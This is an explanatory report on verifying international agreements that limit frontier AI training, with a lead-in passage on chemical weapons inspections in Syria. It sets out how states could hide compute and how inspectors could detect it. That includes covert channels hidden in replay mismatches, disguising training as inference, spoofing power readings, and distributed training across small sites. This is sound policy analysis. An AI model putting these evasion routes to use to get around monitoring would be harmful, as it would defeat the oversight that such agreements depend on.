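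In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which Defence24 says were unfilled. This was the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November its inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

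Even with a cooperative government, inspections in Syria are slow. Inspectors had visited just over 20 of the suspected sites by May 2026, about 14 months after they started. At that rate, they would need roughly another six years to visit the rest. The war with Iran forced them to leave Syria in March 2026, and they did not resume work at the sites until May. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders have also disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating.

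Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's publication that he did not expect to ever have a completely accurate declaration. Money is another constraint. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that unpaid dues, particularly from the United States, might force the organization to cut its deployments to Syria (Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

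In October 2025 the OPCW approved a faster procedure for destroying chemical weapons where inspectors find them, for use in exceptional cases. The procedure must preserve evidence of past attacks, because a bomb that is dangerous to leave in place may also help convict the people who ordered its use.

### Past attacks and future ones

Evidence that arrives 13 years late may still be useful to prosecutors. Syria has detained 18 suspects, including former generals, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. The newly found rockets and documents may help connect the suspects to particular attacks.

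Preventing an attack requires evidence much sooner. Nine days after Ghouta, the US government said it had collected signs of Syrian preparations during the three days before the attack. Even if it had spotted them immediately, and Syria had already been a member of the Convention, inspectors could have taken five days to get inside a suspected site under a challenge inspection. Challenge inspections are better suited to finding a hidden stockpile or factory before anyone prepares an attack.

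Proof of an earlier attack can also give warning, because it shows that a state still has chemical weapons and is willing to use them. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun six months earlier. The next month Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate, and the attack on Douma followed in April 2018. Governments had more than five months' warning that Syria was still using chemical weapons, but they did not prevent it from using them again.

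Intelligence can sometimes support a faster response. In June 2017, without waiting for an inspection, the White House said it had seen Syria preparing another chemical attack and publicly threatened Assad with a "heavy price". Two days later the US defence secretary said Syria seemed to have taken the warning seriously, though outsiders cannot tell whether Syria had planned an attack.

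## How long would a forbidden AI training run take, and how soon could hidden computing be found?

Unlike chemical inspectors, AI inspectors might have a standard quantity to plan around. To train an AI model, a developer runs computers that adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well on a huge body of examples. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most capable models need a great deal of compute, which developers get from specialised AI chips. Inspectors can count these chips, so they could estimate how soon a given stock could train a forbidden model, much as nuclear inspectors estimate enrichment times.

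Analysts often measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A mixed stock of chips with the same capacity as 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. Figures in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) imply that one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development.

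Several proposed agreements would forbid training runs above a *compute threshold*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four specified a number for the threshold. The MIRI draft has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would monitor runs from 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and require a licence from 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that the size of a run is only "sometimes a proxy" for the risk.

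In nuclear arms control, where the term originated, "breakout" has its own meaning, but for AI it means completing a prohibited training run. The owner can then copy the model. The weights may fill terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries a terabyte in about 13 minutes. If other governments shut down the data centre the next day, they might never know whether the owner had already sent a copy elsewhere.

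A training run differs from building a bomb in two ways. A half-trained model may already be useful, so the violator can gain something before the run ends. A finished model still needs chips to run on, so a late discovery might let other governments limit how widely the violator can use it.

### From operations to days

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation below assumes that a training run gets 40 per cent of their full speed:

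training time = training compute / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4).

At 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about seven hours for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training compute | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 79 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 790 |
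| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years | 79,000 |

These times are approximate. They double if the developer gets only 20 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, and they get shorter if it can train with less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster.

Two of the proposals would also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10¹⁹ operations a second, equal to 10,000 H100s at full speed, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10²⁰, equal to 100,000. A developer who kept to the cap would need 7.9 years under the first proposal, or 289 days under the second, to reach the ban at 10²⁷ operations. The caps would work like the limit on Iran's centrifuges in the 2015 deal, because a violator in a hurry would first have to add machines. The MIRI draft goes much further and would require the registration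 of any group of more than 16 H100s. A group of exactly 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

### Why most of the warning comes before the run

A state that already has 100,000 H100s in one data centre could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP overnight. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than the 37 days the IAEA needed to report to its Board on samples from Fordow. So at a known site, inspectors would have to check the computing as it happened or keep the chips from working together on a large run.

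A violator who wants a hidden site has much more to do first, starting with getting the chips. American export controls have created a black market for them in China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents in *Diversion and resale* (2026). At that rate, the whole market would take about seven months to supply 100,000. A government that could take chips from its own companies would be faster, but the companies' customers might notice the loss.

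The chips also need a building and a power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 100,000 would draw about 100 MW. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting power quickly matters most in building data centres, because projects can stall while developers wait for permits and grid connections. It estimates that a year's delay would cost the owner of a 100 MW centre in the United States more than $500 million. Since companies have to wait even with that much at stake, a secret project probably will too, unless a government moves it to the front of the queue. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the demand for power also limits where companies can build gigawatt centres, even within one country.

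These slow stages provide most of the warning. Suppose a state spends 12 months gathering chips and preparing a hidden site, then trains for 29 days. Other governments need 60 days to turn a first signal into a finding they will act on, and 30 more to respond. They can stop the run before it finishes if the first signal comes by day 304, about two months before training starts. If they look only for the run and detect it on its first day, their response will come 61 days after it ends.

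This is a good reason for an agreement to cover chips as well as training. If owning unregistered chips is itself a violation, inspectors can report a hidden site while it is still being built. As with missing uranium, they do not have to prove what the site is for.

If a state hides a working data centre before it signs, the months of warning disappear. It has finished the slow stages before anyone has a right to inspect, and only the training time is left.

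### Doing the same with less

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. According to RAND, the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If this continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. A thousand H100s could then train it in 29 days, in a building that draws 1 MW instead of 100. By then, a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would also allow models far more capable than intended.

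The trend may not continue, and an agreement could slow it by restricting research. A hidden project would also have to discover the new methods itself or get them from others. But methods spread easily. RAND counts them among an AI developer's most strategically valuable assets, partly because a rival who stole them could skip years of work.

Better chips have a similar effect, because a violator needs fewer of them, and so less space and fewer deliveries. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, roughly 80,000 chips, about half of them Nvidia's newer B200s, had the capacity of 141,000 H100s.

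Developers can also make a model more capable without a new large training run. They can train a finished model further in smaller rounds, called *post-training*, or let it do more computing during *inference*, which is when someone uses it. Scher and Thiergart think that agreements may eventually have to focus on these activities. The MIRI draft would already forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP, but 1,000 H100s could do that much in 2.9 days and 100,000 could do it in 42 minutes. A spy who steals the weights of a finished model needs no training run, so there may be no preparations for inspectors to find, and most of the protection against theft has to come from the security of the data centre.

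### Looking for a data centre from outside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists several ways to look for undeclared data centres. Analysts can search satellite and infrared images, equipment suppliers' records, news reports and social media. Inspectors can then visit any suspicious sites. These methods work best together, because an image can show a building with unusual cooling equipment and a supplier's records may show what is inside.

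The cooling equipment matters because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller. The last column in the table counts data centres of every kind. Its figures come from estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might see | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
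|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore stand out.

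The number of candidate sites matters as much as the signs of hidden computing. Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for sites of 10 MW or more is about equal to the number of nuclear sites the IAEA visited in 2024, so an inspectorate of similar size could visit them all, but it could not visit every site above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim think they probably undercounted, because they lacked data on some company-owned centres and on China.

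Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites detect data centres reliably above about 10 MW and may fail below that. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on little evidence, the results of a single computer program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. The program identified every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

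Four misses are not many, since a program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which sites become hard to detect could lie anywhere in that range. This matters for choosing a threshold because a 10 MW site could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and a 3.2 MW site about 4 × 10²⁵. A ban at either level is much easier to police from space than one at 10²⁴, which a site with 79 H100s could break in a year.

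Intelligence agencies may do better than a program built from public information. But the 10 MW figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws a steady load, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, some using up to 500 MW. A load of 1 MW or less does not stand out from those of ordinary businesses. A government breaking the agreement also has no reason to hand over honest records, whereas satellites can observe its territory without its permission.

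Commercial satellite images have already helped outsiders follow the construction of large data centres built openly. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats these images as an independent check on published data-centre lists, which vary in completeness and accuracy. By the time Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more.

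These studies mostly assess whether analysts could find a site, and give little information about how many days they would need. A satellite might pass over a building site every few days, but someone still has to notice the site and rule out innocent explanations. Large data centres take so long to build that this delay may not matter. At a small site, the delay could easily use up all the time available before a breakout.

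### People who might talk

Hundreds of people may know about a project that is hard to see from space. Suppose each has a one in 200 chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent over a year, but 18 per cent over a 29-day training run. With 50 people, the chance over a year is 22 per cent.

People do not decide independently whether to inform, because the same threats and loyalties affect all of them. A report also has to be believable, and an informer at one site may not know what the rest of the project is doing. But the calculation shows why human sources are more useful during a year of preparations than during the run, and why a small site also lowers the violator's risk of being reported.

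A violator might try to avoid large sites by spreading a run over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitors may therefore have to cover sites with only a few thousand chips. Such training is inefficient because the internet carries data between sites much more slowly than the links inside a data centre. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model.

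MIRI nevertheless found that its own draft would not have prevented this kind of training. It proposed registering groups of chips by their total memory as well as their speed, and estimates that this would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites. Installing and repairing machines at tens of thousands of sites would involve many more people who could expose the project. These results come from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and the full report has not been published.

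### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for data centres. They argue that many small sites can act as one and may be hard to find in full. The supply of chips is much easier to watch. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and just three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search only for the chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

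Chip records are better evidence of who owns chips than of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, although nobody has suggested that the missing chips are together.

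Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how well governments already track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's.

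Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with criminal charges and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations and then allows for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because investigators detect a similar share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Without the discounts, the allegations would imply a total of 375,000 at 80 per cent and three million at 10 per cent. With them, this method's central estimate is about 530,000.

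The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that a dealer could sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a central estimate of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because the criminal cases specify quantities.

Other estimates are fairly close. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

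The largest case shows how late public evidence can arrive. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary, and alleged that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they held about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A buyer who put them all in one place could have finished a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, but the charges did not become public until 2026. The US government had stopped shipments to the intermediary long before it announced the case.

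Smugglers have so far been breaking export rules, which is different from hiding chips from arms-control inspectors. Much of the reported trade consisted of small orders, and a chip that entered China illegally may now be in a data centre that China would declare. Still, the trade shows that sellers can lose track of their chips once middlemen are involved. American rules already require exporters to trace the final user, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on middlemen.

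### How much could stay hidden?

The most detailed plan for tolerating some hidden chips is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It imagines that the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the group expects the two countries to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators would trace the others through chip companies' sales records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for a podcast, say about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large centres that governments could declare.

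That is more than outsiders can account for now. A million missing chips would be about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million, and Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 3 per cent. To get down to 1.5 per cent, the two governments would have to find most of the chips that public researchers cannot. They might well find them, because they could demand sales records and send inspectors. The missing share would also fall if the world's stock kept growing and the new chips stayed under control.

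According to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project with the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This seems hard to reconcile with the table of training times. Assuming today's chips are as fast as H100s, 1.5 per cent of them would be about 300,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days.

Ten days is the time needed to complete one prohibited run, while the decade is the time until the hidden project could overpower its rivals. In *Plan A*, the legal projects have nearly all the chips and continue to improve their models, so a cheat with 1.5 per cent of the chips keeps falling behind. If a treaty stopped all legal progress instead, the same cheat could overtake the legal projects much sooner. Governments that adopted a halt would therefore need to find hidden chips faster than those that followed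 *Plan A*.

Even the decade depends on how quickly technology improves. Alexander expects that better chips and methods will eventually let someone train a dangerous model on equipment like a university's. He thinks an agreement between countries that do not trust each other would then become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines. He sees cheap ways to slow this down, but thinks stopping it might take measures that looked authoritarian. He therefore thinks the two countries should use the agreement to achieve their aims within a decade or two.

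## How quickly could inspectors check what a declared data centre is doing?

Even when inspectors know where a state's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. In a large centre, a forbidden run might last a month or only a few hours. Inspectors have to find evidence before the run ends for anyone to switch the machines off in time, though later evidence may still expose the violator.

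Training is hard to distinguish from inference from outside, because both run on the same chips and consist of basic arithmetic. The simplest solution is to let inspectors read the code. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs little new technology, so a state could make up for immature tools by granting more access. But they also expect that a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Most designs therefore try to establish what a data centre is doing without showing inspectors the code or the model.

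### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep a record. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would record a *hash*, a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors could later check whether a copy matches its hash, but they could not recover the weights from the hash.

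Inspectors would choose chips at random and examine them in place or at a neutral site, checking each chip's serial number, reading its hashes and looking for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer would have to supply a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors would then rerun a few short segments of the training, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result roughly matches the next. They would do this on a small, isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so they could learn whether the developer followed the rules without seeing the data.

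The scheme works only if developers cannot fake a transcript that passes. Shavit acknowledged that researchers had already fooled earlier methods of this kind and that nobody had a provably secure one. He suggested making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they cannot know which moments the chips will record. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

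### How many chips, and how often?

The number of chips to inspect follows from the window. A run of a given size that has to finish within W days needs at least n chips. If the owner has C chips in all, a randomly chosen one took part with probability n / C. It also has to have recorded a snapshot. If chips record f snapshots a day on average, the chance that one inspected chip exposes the run is

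(n / C) × (1 − exp(−fW)).

Inspectors then check enough chips to make the chance of missing every chip used in the run acceptably low. The table applies this method to an owner with a million H100s and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts exactly as long as the window. Its figures use Shavit's assumptions of one snapshot per chip every ten days, chips running at full speed, and a 90 per cent chance of detection.

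| Window | Fewest chips needed for the run | Chance that a chip in the run has a snapshot | Chips to inspect in each window | Chips to inspect in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,858 | 95% | 627 | 7,600 |
| 7 days | 16,534 | 50% | 276 | 14,400 |
| 1 day | 115,741 | 10% | 208 | 76,000 |

A fast run uses more chips, so inspectors are more likely to pick one that took part, but they also have to inspect more often, and the chip they pick may not have recorded anything yet. If chips took a snapshot every hour, the one-day window would need only about 6,900 inspections a year, slightly fewer than the 30-day window in the table. But each snapshot interrupts the chip, and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it.

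These inspections find a run only after it has exceeded the limit. A snapshot from before that point doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's calculation therefore covers runs that continue to twice the limit, which inspectors would aim to find within the window after they end. To catch a run before it crosses the limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs and sample chips continuously. Halving the size of run they look for roughly doubles the number of chips they must inspect.

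Chips could also send each hash directly to a server the inspectors trust. The 3,858 chips in the first row would together produce a hash about every four minutes, and inspectors could ask for a transcript the same day. But a state that houses the chips might tamper with them, so inspectors would still have to examine some in person.

Shavit thought inspection was manageable. He estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would double the work if they were as fast as he assumed. A more serious problem is that many chips already in use lack the security features his scheme needs. He also had to exempt some chips from monitoring, because nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other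 heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Watching the cables

More recent designs leave the chips unmodified and record what goes in and out of the data centre. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one that could work with existing chips. Glass splitters copy the light signals in the cables to *network taps*, simple devices that turn the traffic into hashes and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic itself and watches the line to make sure nothing else leaves.

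Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into sealed rooms inside the data centre, where each side has its own computers. The computers check the data against the hashes, replay the computation and determine whether it broke the rules. They release a result only if both sides' computers produce the same one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The tap cannot directly prevent a secret run, but it makes it hard for the operator to get the results out. A model that cannot leave the building, and cannot answer requests without risking an audit, is worth much less to a violator than one already copied elsewhere. Evidence of cheating could therefore still arrive in time after the run ends, provided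 that guards also stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

The taps work continuously, so the detection delay depends mainly on how often inspectors audit the records and how long a replay takes. Suppose 1,000 of a centre's 100,000 H100s are secretly training a model, and the operator hides this by falsifying one per cent of the work in its records. If inspectors replay 100 random items a day, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding a false one on the first day and a 95 per cent chance by the third. The secret run needs 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so detection by the third day would leave governments more than three weeks to stop it.

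If the operator instead puts every chip on the run for one night, almost any item the inspectors pick will expose it, but the run will be over before the next daily audit. Stopping it would require audits about every hour and someone on hand to turn off the power.

Inspectors need no more checks for a large data centre than for a small one. If they replay 3,000 randomly chosen records and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion.

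### What could leak from a replay?

An operator has reason to fear the sealed rooms, because they hold its model weights and customers' data next to a rival's computers. Stealing a whole model through a very slow hidden channel would be impractical, since a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to copy at 1,000 bits a second. But a valuable training method might fit on a few pages, and Cankaya warns in a draft that even a few bits could matter.

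Inspectors, by contrast, worry that the operator will hide forbidden results in ordinary traffic. A replay may not match the original exactly, because adding numbers in a different order slightly changes how chips round them. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a centre with 200,000 chips running at full load could send out up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

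Exact replay would close most of that gap, but whether it is practical is disputed. A reader of the draft objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would spoil the replay, and that removing all such components would slow honest and dishonest work alike, so operators might move serious work to chips outside the system. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, already runs its models this way. Another company, Thinking Machines, reports a slowdown of about 5 per cent. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, which Cankaya agrees is harder. Cankaya would begin with inference and, until training checks are ready, audit models after they are trained, which means that evidence about a new model would arrive after its training run.

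False alarms are another difficulty. If inspectors replay 10,000 items a day and one honest item in 10,000 fails to match, they will have one false alarm a day to investigate. The reader argued that a cheat could hide among such failures while inspectors learned to ignore them. Judging a computation's purpose is even less certain than checking whether it matches, and the draft relies partly on AI programs for that judgment. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors in advance and agree on how to investigate them, but has not yet worked out that procedure.

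Another approach would let the operator run the replay on its own machines, so inspectors would never handle its secrets. They would check only that each answer came from a small amount of input and computing. By one developer's informal estimate, a request of a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) needs about two megabytes of input. A single training step for a large model needs 10 to 20 terabytes of stored data, several million times as much. An input limit set between these two amounts might rule out training without anyone reading the code, though the proposal is new.

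### Slowing a run down

Inspectors can also gain time by slowing down large training runs. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, while inference for one user needs only a few dozen to a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between them. Inspectors would check the cabling and leave cameras behind, but would not need to see any code. If someone reconnected a fast cable, the cameras could show it the same day.

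It is uncertain how much this would slow a training run. An informal analysis of *Plan A* considers a limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack of chips. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights takes about 28 hours, whereas ordinary training produces an update roughly every ten seconds. But developers can compress updates and send them less often, and the analysis estimates that a run using these methods might take only ten times as long as normal. Its author is not an expert and took some of the figures from ChatGPT. The published experiments behind the estimate involved about 20 groups of chips, while a frontier data centre would have thousands.

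A tenfold slowdown would stretch the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s to 289 days, giving slower detection methods much longer to work. The analysis aims for a thousandfold slowdown because *Plan A* hopes at best to leave only 0.1 per cent of the world's computing unmonitored, and beyond a thousandfold a violator would do better to use hidden chips. If 1.5 per cent stayed hidden, as *Plan A* expects, hidden chips would become the better option at a slowdown of about 67 times.

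One of the plan's contributors replied that inspectors must limit incoming traffic too, since hidden chips could otherwise work with declared ones. Tight limits would also hinder permitted uses that move a lot of data, especially video.

*Memory wipes* would make the limits harder to evade, because chips that rarely communicate have to store their progress between exchanges, and a wipe would erase it. To prove a wipe, inspectors fill a rack's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. A machine that has kept space for anything else will be missing some of those pieces. Afterwards, the operator reloads only approved models.

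In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe a rack and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Cankaya's draft estimates that wiping a whole group of racks would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. The *Plan A* contributor suggested keeping the drives outside the racks, which might reduce a wipe to 43 minutes, and thought faster links could reduce it to minutes. Nobody has yet demonstrated this.

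The difference matters because, according to the informal analysis, wipes need to happen more than once a day. At that frequency, a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work, while a 43-minute wipe twice a day would use 6 per cent of a rack's time. Inspectors would not learn from a wipe what the chips had been doing, so wipes also leak very little information.

### Letting the chips report

Chips could report on their work more directly than in Shavit's scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes chips that sign a certificate for each result, stating which code and data produced it. Inspectors could read the certificates almost at once, without inferring anything from cables or power meters.

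Inspectors would have to trust the chip, though, and its security features may not be good enough. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Inspectors may also distrust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. Software updates usually cannot fix a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

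Cankaya's draft advises against relying on chips that two rival states must both trust. It argues that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. With the taps and sealed rooms, by contrast, each side trusts its own electronics and checks the other's output. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones that they can take to a laboratory.

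A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone forces it open. The processor could also stop the chip from running without a current licence. Governments would then not have to find a violation and decide on a response before the run finished. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's computing for other reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

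### Proofs that give nothing else away

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing why. An operator could use one to prove that an answer came from an approved model while keeping the model's weights secret. Inspectors would still use taps to record the answers, but they would not need a sealed room.

The proofs are slow to produce. In one small, informal experiment, proving a single step of inference took over a million times as long as running it. zkLLM, a more developed system, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a computation on 2,048 tokens by a language model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that rate, the chip could produce about 108 proofs a day.

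Random sampling makes this less of an obstacle. In a draft, Cankaya considers a centre with 200,000 chips that sets some aside for proofs.

| Chips making proofs | Proofs a day | Highest share of forbidden work that a clean day leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.028% |

The figures in the last column are at 95 per cent confidence. If shares of requests correspond to shares of computing, 2.7 per cent is equivalent to the work of about 5,400 chips. That many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months. At 0.028 per cent, equivalent to 56 chips, even a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take well over a year. According to the draft, each proof should cost ten times as much for a model a hundred times larger.

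The informal experiment led its author to a similar conclusion. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, 0.1 per cent of a centre's computing could prove one token in a billion. The *Plan A* contributor at first agreed, but after talking to specialists reported that each proof might also have to cover all the earlier text in the conversation, which could multiply the computing needed by another 10,000. The experiment's author disputed this, but admitted underestimating how much hidden data an operator could send before a check caught it, which was tens of terabytes rather than a few gigabytes.

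The disagreement greatly affects how often checks would happen. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, one check per billion tokens means a check every 2.5 seconds. With the extra factor of 10,000, there would be one about every seven hours, which is as long as the shortest run on 100,000 H100s.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

These records and proofs cover only the work that the operator has declared, so inspectors also have to know that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then comparing the total with the declared work.

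The sensors reveal few secrets but are imprecise. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20 per cent. They suggest letting inspectors see the code temporarily while measuring how much power permitted work uses, so that inspectors can investigate later departures from that pattern. In one informal test, an AI model trained a small neural network in a way that made the chip's power use trace the outline of a reclining man. A power reading that looks like permitted work may therefore not be good evidence that the chip is doing that work.

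Even with accurate totals, inspectors cannot match all of a data centre's computation to declared work, much as they cannot account for all the material at a large plutonium plant. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at the usual 40 per cent of full speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the operator can account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁵ is enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁵.

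### Which of these tools are ready?

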